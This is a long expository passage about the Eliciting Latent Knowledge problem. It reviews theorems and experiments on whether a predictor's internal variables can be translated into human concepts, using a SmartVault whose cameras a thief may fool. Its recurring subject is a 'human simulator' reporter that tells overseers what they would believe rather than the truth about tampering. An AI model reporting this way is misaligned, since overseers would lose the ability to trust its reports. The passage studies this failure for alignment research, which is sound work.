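A commenter on *Natural Latents* raised the same difficulty. If a person and an AI start with the same predictions, the AI could learn more about future observations, and the person could in principle read a redundant variable from the AI's latent without making those observations. The remaining challenge, the commenter wrote, is that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. One of the two authors agreed, and added that an AI that keeps learning would probably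 also have trouble meeting the requirement that the agents agree.

### Agents that do not make the same predictions

People want an AI predictor because it forecasts better than they do, so it's strange to assume that both make the same forecasts. Another commenter pointed out that if approximate agreement were enough, a superintelligence only slightly better than people at modelling some part of reality would have latent variables there that approximately map to human ones. The reply was that the theorems are not always robust to approximate agreement. A version built on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that predicts by weighing all possible programs, is robust, and there are probably other ways around the problem.

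The short proof requires mediation and redundancy to hold under the same probabilities, so it can fail when the two models assign different ones. Suppose the owner thinks the camera and the scale practically always agree about the diamond, but the predictor has examined the plan and expects a hack to make them disagree half the time. "The diamond is there" is then redundant in the owner's model but not under the predictor's probabilities.

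If f1 reads the camera and f2 reads the scale, the owner could check for this by drawing many sample forecasts from the predictor and counting how often the two readings match. If they nearly always match, redundancy holds under the predictor's own probabilities and the proof applies, whatever the owner believed beforehand. But a hack that fools the camera and the scale in the same way also passes this test.

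A predictor could also fail to mediate. Some models generate a sequence one piece at a time, using everything they have produced so far. Such a model can use the first minute of footage to make the second match it, so its internal state before the first frame need not contain whatever connects them. Counting the finished first minute as part of the latent would restore mediation, but then a translator could satisfy the theorem using only the video.

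The strict definition of redundancy also has an unsolved problem. Many quantities, such as a coin's bias, can only be estimated from the data. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post, used a looser condition under which X1 and X2 only have to give the same information about the latent. When Wentworth and Lorell published the newer paper, they announced a proof that a strict natural latent exists wherever a loose one does, even approximately. They later added that the proof had "a fatal flaw" and that the problem was still open. The theorem about strict latents is unaffected, but it is less clear how many everyday concepts it applies to.

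When asked about uses in AI safety, one of them also said that anyone trying to apply this work directly to language models is probably deeply confused. The plan was to work out the core of a theory of agency first.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that mediates between the parts of the data, whereas a world model has many variables of different scope. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, set out in a 2025 paper, deals with systems of latents. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any question a guest has asked. Their only aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If two answers depend on the same information, they fetch less if they write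 it once, in a notebook tagged with both questions.

In the mathematical version, the answers are given variables and the notebooks are latents. For any set of questions, the sum of the entropies of the latents fetched, each conditional on the more general latents above it, is at least the joint entropy of the answers. If the two are equal for every set of questions, the system is a perfect condensation.

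*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is picked at random from two options on that topic. Any two of the words together contain three bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. If every word has its own notebook, each notebook holds two bits, and answering a question about two words requires reading four bits because both notebooks record the topic. If the topic is instead stored in a separate notebook tagged with all three words, the same question requires reading three bits, which is the minimum.

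Kirchner's example shows that one notebook per question is not always best when guests can ask about several things at once. Some commenters on Demski's review had suspected that it always would be, which would make the theory empty. Demski admits that the assumption that guests can ask about several things at once is hard to justify except by the results it makes possible.

Eisenstat proved that good condensations of the same given variables must correspond. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes the perfect case. For any group of given variables, each model has a bundle of the latent that contributes to exactly that group and all the latents that contribute to larger groups containing it. The two models' bundles for that group are functions of each other. Eisenstat's more general theorem covers imperfect condensations and allows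 for information leaking into neighbouring concepts. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which all the variables share a single latent.

The redundancy condition also applies to condensation. A perfect condensation exists only if each latent can be worked out from any one of the given variables it contributes to. Demski notes that some data have no perfect or even approximate condensation.

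The correspondence theorem may not apply to an alien predictor, for several reasons. One is that the predictor may not condense, because training rewards accurate forecasts and does not penalize fetching notebooks. Gillen and Chiang compare several models of 36 points that fall into clusters. A model that generates the points one after another scores perfectly on the whole set, because a request for all the points retrieves nothing unnecessary, but it scores very badly on most smaller sets. A model organized around the centres and shapes of the clusters does much better on those. Both can be accurate models of the data, but the correspondence theorem would give little guidance on how to translate between them.

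The choice of given variables matters even more in the vault example. Demski writes that they need not be directly observable and that it's better to think of them as questions of interest. If they are moments of footage, a perfect condensation contains only the information needed to reconstruct the footage, so it leaves out a theft that left no trace there. If "Is the diamond in the vault?" is a given variable, the latents have to account for it. But then the theorem assumes that the predictor and the owner already share a variable for the diamond, which the translator was meant to supply.

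In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks for conditions loose enough to fit interesting data and strict enough to force models to agree. His main example uses several biased dice and observations that each combine rolls of a few of them. With enough well-mixed observations, good models have to recover the biases. He calls the example somewhat artificial and asks for better ones. He also sees reasons to think that even a version of his conditions adapted to geometry will not fit natural data, such as the colours at different points of a visual scene. This limitation is relevant to the SmartVault, whose predictor forecasts camera footage.

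Even when the variables of two models correspond, they may not match one-to-one. Eisenstat describes two models of a random walk (a path built from random steps) that divide time at different points. No variable in one model equals a variable in the other, but a few variables from one together nearly determine each variable in the other. A reporter could still work in this case, since it can combine several of the predictor's variables to answer one question.

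The theory sets no limit on how hard the combining could be. Demski's clerks follow any instructions perfectly, and their mental effort isn't counted, which he lists as a weakness. A commenter on his review asked why condensation offers any hope for interpretability. The reply was that it proves that different minds share structure under some conditions, and gives researchers a framework for proving more. The commenter then asked how strong that evidence was, and complained that mathematical theories of alignment tend to leave out something as important as the amount of computation required. Kirchner found that the scoring rule ranks methods for extracting concepts from small networks sensibly, but had not tested whether two good condensations of real data agree.

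### A theorem with a linear map

Results about language models come closer to specifying what the translation looks like. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden, human-interpretable concepts generate text, and studies what a network learns from predicting the next token. If z stands for the concepts and x for the text so far, the network's internal representation f(x) is approximately

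f(x) ≈ A log p(z | x) + b

Here log p(z | x) is a list of the log-probabilities of the concepts' values given the text, A is a matrix, and b is a fixed vector. Such a linear map is about as simple as a translation can be.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) states two conditions. The possible next tokens must be diverse enough that the network's internal vectors for them point in enough independent directions. The text so far, x, must also nearly determine the concepts, z, so that the conditional entropy H(z | x) is close to zero.

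The map runs from concepts to the network, but a reporter has to go from the network back to concepts, which it can do only if the matrix preserves the concept it reports. The thrifty predictor is an example of how a concept could be lost. The real diamond and the perfect fake lead to the same later footage, so a matrix could cancel the difference between them without making any forecast worse, and neither condition rules this out. The theorem also assumes that human concepts generate the data, which excludes the messy mismatches that ARC worries about most.

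### What a competent agent has to know

A last group of theorems, which the subtitle of *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) calls selection theorems, concerns what an agent must contain given how well it performs. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) argues that an agent that keeps performing well when its circumstances change must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a related claim about agents with general abilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to environments that involve chance. The usual measure of performance in such work is regret, the gap between what an agent achieves and the best any agent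 could have achieved.

These results count against the idea that a competent AI could do without a model of the world. They help less with ontology mismatch. To prove anything about an agent's regret, a theorist must first choose variables to describe the environment. The theorem can then show that the agent's behaviour depends on how those variables are related, but not that the agent computes with them, because two networks that behave identically have the same regret even if their internal computations differ.

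Even if a theorist includes "the diamond is in the vault" among the variables, the SmartVault's search is scored only on footage. The system can therefore have zero regret while treating the diamond and a perfect fake as the same, as long as later footage would be the same for both. If people scored it on the real diamond under enough different conditions, it would have to track the real diamond. But they could do that only if they could check on the diamond after the tampering, in which case they would hardly need the reporter.

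## Whether trained networks share variables with each other and with people

Theorems can establish that two models share variables if certain conditions hold, but we need experiments to find out whether trained networks share variables. Researchers have compared networks with one another, with people's judgements and, in chess, with players weaker than the network.

Most of these comparisons test whether two systems arrange the same inputs in similar ways, but a translator can work only if the predictor's state determines the answer to a question. Suppose a network marks a fake diamond with a tiny shift in one of its numbers. The shift would hardly affect which scenes the network places close together, so a comparison of arrangements would miss it, but a reporter could still read it. Similar arrangements are therefore only indirect evidence that a translator exists, and a translator could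 exist without them.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that these vectors are converging across networks. They hypothesized that as networks grow, they approach one shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different data or different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's view that the things people perceive are shadows of an ideal reality.

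To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues gave both the same inputs and listed each input's nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the other inputs with the most similar vectors. The score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, averaged over all inputs, so identical networks score 1. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of visual tasks shared more neighbours with one another. To compare vision models with language models, they gave the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or real disagreement.

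They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also offer a mathematical argument about an idealized world of separate events, in which a network learns to tell which observations occur close together in time. For two observations a and b, the trained network's vectors satisfy

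f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

The left side measures how similar the two vectors are. The right side measures how much more often *a* occurs near *b* than in general. A network trained on pictures and another trained on text will learn the same similarities if each event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share a picture or a description.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only if observations lose no information. That condition fails in the SmartVault, where a real diamond and a perfect fake are different events that produce the same footage. When observations do lose information, they expect alignment only up to a level set by what the two kinds of data have in common. They also restrict the argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a specialized system may do better with shortcuts. A predictor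 that only has to forecast one building's cameras could be specialized in this way.

### Which similarities survive a correction for size

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores without having more in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traced this to two causes. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities among a set of inputs at once. Its expected value is above zero even for unrelated random vectors, and it rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so wide networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

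The correction consists of shuffling which caption goes with which picture and repeating the whole search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, Gröger and colleagues set a threshold T that about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score:

corrected score = (score − T) / (1 − T), or 0 if the score is below T

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The correlation between the most common version of CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation between neighbour-list overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between those inputs.

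Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so this comparison changes two things at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure finds the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into a single tree for each network, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also generally rose with model size. The trend faded for both trees and neighbour lists when the shared links also had to match closely in length. A translator could still work despite mismatched distances, because a space can be stretched or squeezed without losing information.

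The number of pictures poses a more serious problem. In a collection of 1,024, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision model and a language model on collections of different sizes. The overlap between their lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Some decline was to be expected, since ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test, but the overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, fell far less. When the lists were allowed to grow to 1 percent of the collection, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable.

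They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, so missing information doesn't explain the whole gap. The difference between coarse and fine structure was less clear in their tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. Vision and language models reached an agreement of 0.79 on the layout of whole categories, about 84 percent of the 0.94 reached by the least similar pair of vision models. On the ordering of pictures within a category, they reached 77–85 percent of the agreement between vision models, so by this measure the models shared the fine order about as well as the coarse layout.

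The link between capability and agreement may also be weakening. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer models' agreement with vision models levelled off instead of continuing the 2024 trend. The trend partly continued when they used a measure closer to plain text prediction.

High similarity between networks need not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike (CKA score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data, not to a common model of reality. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), even researchers who think the evidence for convergence is overwhelming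 do not agree on what the networks are converging on.

Nearly all of this work is on networks that process still images or text. The SmartVault's predictor forecasts how actions will change what a camera sees. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models of that kind as largely unexplored.

### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks arrange their inputs in the same way, we should be able to translate between them by matching the arrangements, without examples of which vector corresponds to which. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) for text embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million vectors from each of two models. The two sets come from different passages,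 so no vector in one set has a counterpart in the other.

Small networks translate each model's vectors into a shared space and from there into either model's own space. Other networks, called discriminators, are trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to make them fail. Training penalizes any change in a vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model, or that makes a round trip through the other model's space. It also penalizes changes in how similar two vectors are after translation. In an experiment with one pair of models, accuracy fell to zero when Jha and colleagues left out the round-trip penalty, the similarity penalty or the discriminators for the shared space.

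To test a translator, they embedded 65,536 passages with both models and split them into batches of 8,192. Within each batch, they translated the vectors from one model and checked how often the closest vector from the other model belonged to the same passage. Across five models and both directions of translation, it did for 82 to 100 percent of passages, whereas random guessing would be right about once in 8,192 tries.

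This result is impressive, but the range includes some easy cases. Three of the five models were derived from the same earlier network, BERT, and their vectors already matched 99 to 100 percent of the time without translation. Translations among these three make up six of the 20 directions. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, succeeded for 0 to 72 percent of passages, depending on the partner and the direction.

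A simpler method works even better on the text models. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, grouped each model's vectors into about 20 clusters and matched clusters between models using the similarities among each model's own clusters. He then fitted a rotation that maps one set of vectors onto the other, and refined it by repeatedly matching nearby vectors. Using 60,000 sentences and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, the method ranked the correct passage first 96 to 100 percent of the time.

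Dar's result bears on how complicated translation has to be. A rotation of a 768-dimensional space is a table of 768 × 768 numbers, however subtle the meanings of the passages. If something like a rotation related an advanced predictor's variables to human ones, the translator would stay small. These experiments give little reason to expect that, because all the models learned from human text to do the same job, and none has more than 278 million parameters. The translation is also from one network's vectors to another's, so a person still has to find out what either set means.

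Matching by shape would appeal to someone building a reporter because it needs no labels. But it can confuse two concepts that have the same relations to everything else, because swapping them leaves the arrangement unchanged. A rare event also contributes very little to the shape of a million vectors, so a translator could get that event wrong and still satisfy every objective almost perfectly.

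### Comparisons with people

The SmartVault's owner needs a translation into human concepts. Networks often learn from text people wrote and photographs people chose to take, so some overlap with human concepts is to be expected. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the vectors that language models form when they infer a concept from context. These vectors predicted people's judgements and closely matched patterns of activity in the human brain, although the models had learned only by predicting text.

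It is less clear whether models and people draw the same distinctions within a concept. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) treats this as a tradeoff between compression and meaning. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. That takes less memory and keeps what matters for most purposes, but loses the breed. A person and a model could both have a concept of the incident but include different details in it. The study uses measures from information theory and geometry to find where models and people differ in this way, but cautions that these measures don't capture every aspect of human abstraction.

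For a reporter, the important question is whether models match people better or worse as they become more capable. The older evidence suggests that they match better. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 word concepts. Both models matched people well on dimensions such as emotion and less well on the senses and movement, and GPT-4 came closer than GPT-3.5. Its gains were associated with its additional training on images. Huh and colleagues also cite earlier work on colour words, which found that the distances between colours in language models resembled human perception more closely as the models grew.

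*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, derives a more general prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains and networks both approach the same representation of reality, larger models should match brain activity better than smaller ones, and models trained on several kinds of data should match it better than models trained on one.

Even if that prediction holds for existing models, the trend could reverse. While a model knows less than people about some subject, it can improve by learning distinctions people already make. Once it knows more than they do, further improvement may have to come from distinctions they don't make. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so comparing them can't show what happens beyond that point. The levelling off that Koepke and colleagues found doesn't show this either, because they compared language models with vision models rather than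 with people.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero surpassed human chess players after learning only by playing against itself, so any resemblance between its concepts and theirs can't come from imitation. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method to extract chess concepts from the network and find positions that illustrate them. They then worked with four top grandmasters, who all became better at solving such positions.

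This is evidence that people can learn at least some concepts they lack. The grandmasters presumably had no name for what they learned, but they could still use it. Schut and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero's knowledge may extend beyond what humans know but is ultimately within their grasp. Four players are too few to support that general claim. The study could also teach only concepts that its method had extracted, so concepts too tangled to extract would not have counted as failures.

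Chess is also an unusually favourable setting. The player and the network both see the whole board and share its pieces, squares and rules. When AlphaZero chooses a strange move, a grandmaster can play out the continuation and see what it achieves. In condensation's terms, the player and the network start from the same given variables, and a new concept is a new way of organizing them. The owner of the SmartVault can't see the diamond once the cameras have been fooled, and has no way to check on it comparable to playing out a position.

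ARC's problem is easier in one respect, because the reporter doesn't have to teach anyone the predictor's concepts. But the owner can't check the reporter's answers and has to trust the translation, whereas the grandmasters could test what they had learned.

### What an average can miss

Most of the similarity scores are averages over many inputs, and the owner may care about a single input. Suppose two predictors arrange 1,023 scenes identically and disagree about only one, in which a thief fools the camera. One predictor places it among the thefts and the other among the quiet nights. If a scene's score is the fraction of its ten nearest neighbours that the two predictors share, this scene scores zero. If it is also a neighbour of about ten other scenes in each predictor, some 20 further scenes lose one shared neighbour out of ten. The total loss is 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3, which over 1,024 scenes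 leaves an average score of about 0.997. The average is nearly perfect even though the predictors disagree completely about the theft.

Jha and colleagues got a similar result when they trained their translators on questions and answers from Wikipedia and tested them on patients' medical records, whose vocabulary rarely appears in the training text. For translation between two of the models, GTR and E5, the average similarity between the translated vectors and the correct ones barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. But the share of passages whose correct match ranked first fell from 84 percent to 1 percent. Medical records are probably so alike that a translated vector can be close to all of them without identifying the right one.

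They also tested whether a specific fact survives translation. For each translated record, they found the ten closest matches among 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if any of them was correct. They succeeded for 9 to 36 percent of records when translating between models that didn't share an ancestor, compared with 76 to 100 percent when the same model had embedded both the records and the descriptions. So translation lost much of the information about patients' diseases that the original vectors contained.

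Training on some medical records might well close much of that gap. The SmartVault's owner can't do the same for a theft that looks normal on every camera, because nobody could recognize the theft and label it correctly for the training set.

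## Why labelled examples do not settle which translator is right

Even if a faithful translator exists, training has to find it among the other rules that fit the labels. Suppose a predictor's latent state contains four yes-or-no features: whether the footage shows a diamond on the pedestal, whether a thief has replaced the camera feed with a fake, whether it is night, and whether a guard is on duty. Suppose also that thieves fake the feed only when they have taken the diamond. The diamond is in the vault exactly when the footage shows it and the feed is genuine.

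Four features have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A rule for answering "Is the diamond in the vault?" picks yes or no for each combination, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Each label on a new combination eliminates half of the rules that remain. With n features and m labelled combinations,

rules that fit = 2^(2ⁿ − m)

The owner can correctly label the eight combinations in which the feed is genuine, and also labels two of the four in which the feed is fake but shows an empty pedestal. These ten labels are consistent with 2⁶ = 64 rules, which split evenly between "yes" and "no" on each of the six unlabelled combinations. Only four of the 64 give the right answer every time a fake feed shows a diamond. The 64 also include the human simulator's rule, which here is to answer "yes" if the footage shows a diamond.

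Most of the other rules are absurd. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They set such cases aside and expect them to be eliminated by a realistic regularizer (a term added to the training loss to penalize some property of the reporter). The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it is a sensible rule that people use themselves.

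### Labels on a consequence

Sometimes people can label only a consequence of the facts they care about. Suppose the vault has two doors and a lamp that lights when exactly one is open. If a and b stand for "the first door is open" and "the second door is open", the lamp shows a XOR b. The owner labels whether the lamp is lit and hopes the system will learn to recognize the state of each door.

The doors can be in four states, and a map from true states to reported states can send each one to any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 maps. Extra requirements reduce the number:

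| Requirement added | Maps left |
|---|---|
| None | 256 |
| The reported doors always imply the right lamp | 16 |
| Different true states get different reports | 4 |
| The report on each door depends only on that door | 2 |
| Someone labels the doors themselves in one scene | 1 |

The last two maps are the correct one and the one that swaps open and shut for both doors. Swapping both never changes whether exactly one door is open, so no number of lamp labels can distinguish (a, b) from (not a, not b).

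In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in systems that recognize concepts in an image and then apply known rules to them. A system takes what they call a reasoning shortcut when it predicts the labels as well as possible using concepts with the wrong meaning. In one of their examples, a car that has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians can classify every training scene correctly while mistaking pedestrians for red lights. If these concepts are then reused in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, it will drive at the pedestrians.

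They also derived a formula for the number of maps that fit. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α a map from true concepts to learned ones, and β the known rule that turns concepts into a label. The count is

the number of maps α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data

For the two doors, this gives the 16 maps in the table, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) points out that predicting the labels well rules out shortcuts only if each label is compatible with a single combination of concepts, which is rare.

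The formula assumes that the input determines the true concepts. This excludes cases like the thrifty predictor, whose state is the same for a real diamond and a perfect fake. Shortcuts therefore occur even when all the information needed for a correct translation is available. In experiments, Marconato and colleagues found them even with large, unbiased data sets.

Extra tasks that use the same concepts can help. If a system must predict both the sum and the product of two handwritten digits, the two results determine the digits up to their order. But it can be hard to know when the tasks are sufficient. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) consider maps that keep different concept values distinct. They prove that a shortcut remains if swapping two values in a valid map produces another valid map, but that shortcuts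 can also remain when no such swap does. They also prove that deciding whether all shortcuts have been ruled out is coNP-complete. A proposed shortcut can be checked quickly, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that there are none.

Labelling the concepts directly is more effective. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image of each digit can distinguish between maps that otherwise fit equally well, because it shows what that digit looks like. This works for digits because a new seven looks much like the labelled one.

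The SmartVault's owner also labels the concept directly, by saying whether the diamond is there. In the analysis by Marconato and colleagues, such labels force the map to be right about the labelled concept in the labelled situations but do not restrict it elsewhere. How much the labels help therefore depends heavily on which situations someone can label.

### Better-informed labellers

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get correct labels for scenes that would fool a person watching the screen. The simplest is to have a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the viewers, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks those, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter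 that simulates this viewer gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

A better simulator can check all hundred weaknesses. A person could have thought of each one, so the simulator can find them by doing more thorough inference in the human's own Bayes net. Perfect inference would be far too slow, so the simulator does as well as it can. It will miss some of the operator's tricks, but only ones that the predictor has also failed to recognize, and the direct translator misses those too. The translator therefore does no better than the simulator on any scene in the training data. The two reporters give different answers later, when the AI exploits something missing from the human net, such as a way to corrupt a computer's memory that relies on physics nobody knows.

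A reporter that learns from an operator's labels to say whatever the operator knows may still not reveal the unknown effect. Operators know their own plans, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a human operator who triggered the effect would probably have done so by accident, and would be as surprised as the viewer. They concede that this isn't the most likely explanation for such a scene, but they still think the reporter could plausibly generalize this way, since nothing so improbable appears in training.

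The owner could instead use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics before they operate the vault. Several proposals for doing this safely break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these proposals work perfectly, but in their counterexample teaching people takes too much computation. For example, gradient descent might learn to predict how proteins fold with much less computation than it takes to train a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. ARC wants an honest reporter to add only a little to the computation needed for training, and within that limit human understanding could lag behind the predictor. A reporter that reasons as well as it can within the best model people could come to understand under that limit would fit all their labels, but it would miss any tampering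 that relied on something beyond that model.

The counterexample shows only that such a gap is possible. Christiano and colleagues say that a builder could defeat it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They suspect that these groups would have the advantage if the mismatch concerned fundamental physics, because people could track how the new structures produce the familiar ones.

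The third approach is imitative generalization, in which people adopt the changes to their Bayes net that predict best, instead of discovering those changes themselves. The search for these changes uses a learned model of how people would predict after each one, and it penalizes changes that people find improbable. This could close the gap between what gradient descent can learn and what science can discover, but the best model may no longer have a node for the diamond, and people could then label little except the footage.

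If people recognized the diamond somewhere in the new model, they could use that correspondence to train a reporter. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure that identifies the right correspondence in any model, and they don't have one. The owner therefore has to search for a translator again, and a naive search may again find a human simulator, this time of a person with the best understandable model.

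Each of these approaches extends the range of scenes that people can label, which could prevent many real failures. None guarantees that the reporter will be honest outside that range, because the reporter can still simulate the labeller and whatever help the labeller had. Christiano and colleagues therefore turn to regularizers.

### When some labels are wrong

Labellers' mistakes favour the human simulator over the faithful translator only when they are systematic, since neither reporter can predict random slips. If a certain kind of reflection always makes people think the diamond is missing, the simulator answers "no" whenever that reflection appears and gets a lower loss.

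Very few labelling mistakes may be enough to cancel the advantage a regularizer gives the translator. Suppose the translator gives 99.9 percent probability to the true answer and the labeller marks the opposite one. With the usual logarithmic loss, this label adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to the translator's loss, but almost nothing to the loss of a simulator that predicts the mistake. If the regularizer gives the translator a 500-bit advantage, fifty such mistakes cancel it, which is an error rate of one in 20 million among a billion labels.

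Christiano and colleagues have further reasons for setting errors aside, besides the difficulty of the problem without them. A method that prefers the translator when all the labels are right will also tolerate some number of errors, and it is hard to know how few are needed before knowing how large this margin is. They also see several promising ways to reduce the errors:

- The loss could penalize an answer only if a person judges it unambiguously worse than some alternative. Arbitrary choices of wording would then no longer help the simulator.
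- An AI critic could point out how a labeller might be mistaken. It would do no harm if people often ended up unsure and gave no label, provided they remained confident about enough scenes.
- Developers could look for the few examples that most affect how the reporter answers where the two reporters disagree, and then relabel or discard them.
- A more efficient training method would need fewer labels. If 10,000 were enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable.

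Christiano and colleagues see a problem with the last of these. Sharing parameters with the predictor might help a reporter learn faster, but it could favour the simulator. An honest reporter may also need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where translation is complicated.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment cited by Christiano and colleagues, disagrees that errors are secondary. He is tentatively optimistic about solving the problem for current machine learning but expects it to return with sufficiently powerful AI, because the best possible predictor of a person's labels will always model that person. A critic can expose a mistake that a person would recognize once it was pointed out, but this would be less useful if the explanation depended on concepts the person lacked.

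### Unlabelled data and interventions

Unlabelled footage is plentiful and contains no labelling mistakes, but its structure alone cannot, in general, reveal the variables that people use. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning a disentangled representation, in which each variable tracks one of the underlying factors that generated the data, is generally impossible from unlabelled data without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

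A case with two factors shows the idea. Let u be the brightness of a room and v its temperature, each measured from its average, and suppose that they are independent and follow the same bell curve. Define two mixtures:

x = (u + v)/√2 and y = (u − v)/√2

The mixtures x and y have the same spread as u and v. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of u and v. Those variances are equal, so the covariance is zero, which for variables like these implies independence. So x and y are also independent and follow the same bell curve as u and v. A world built from x and y can therefore produce exactly the same footage as one built from u and v, and the footage can't show which pair people have words for.

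*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that even infinite data would not help. The theorem covers all sets of independent factors with a probability density, not only those that follow a bell curve. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020) cautions that what is impossible for arbitrary data may still be possible in practice. Real data may have structure that breaks the symmetry, which is presumably why Jha and colleagues could match text models without paired examples.

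In the example, translation is easy because u equals (x + y)/√2. If people know that the formula is a weighted sum of x and y, they can find the weights by labelling the brightness in two suitable scenes. Without that knowledge, they cannot rule out the infinitely many curved formulas that fit the same two labels.

Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal state, which seems to give much stronger evidence than labels on its answers. They use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. An alignment map turns the network's activations into new variables, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The researchers run the network on one input, replace one of these variables with its value from another input, and let the network finish. They then check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. The fraction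 of outputs that match is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main assumptions are that different inputs lead to different activations and that each layer can produce every possible output. Roughly, the activations then still contain all the information in the input, so a flexible enough map can run the algorithm itself.

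They tested this with a task in which a language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their maps reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly initialized language models, which had learned nothing. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task.

Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence of a correct translation unless something limits the map. Most researchers use linear maps, which avoid the trivial result but can find only information that the network stores linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. They also found that the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as a language model trained. A map's complexity therefore partly reflects what a network has learned, but they know of no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

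### Making any consistent answers true

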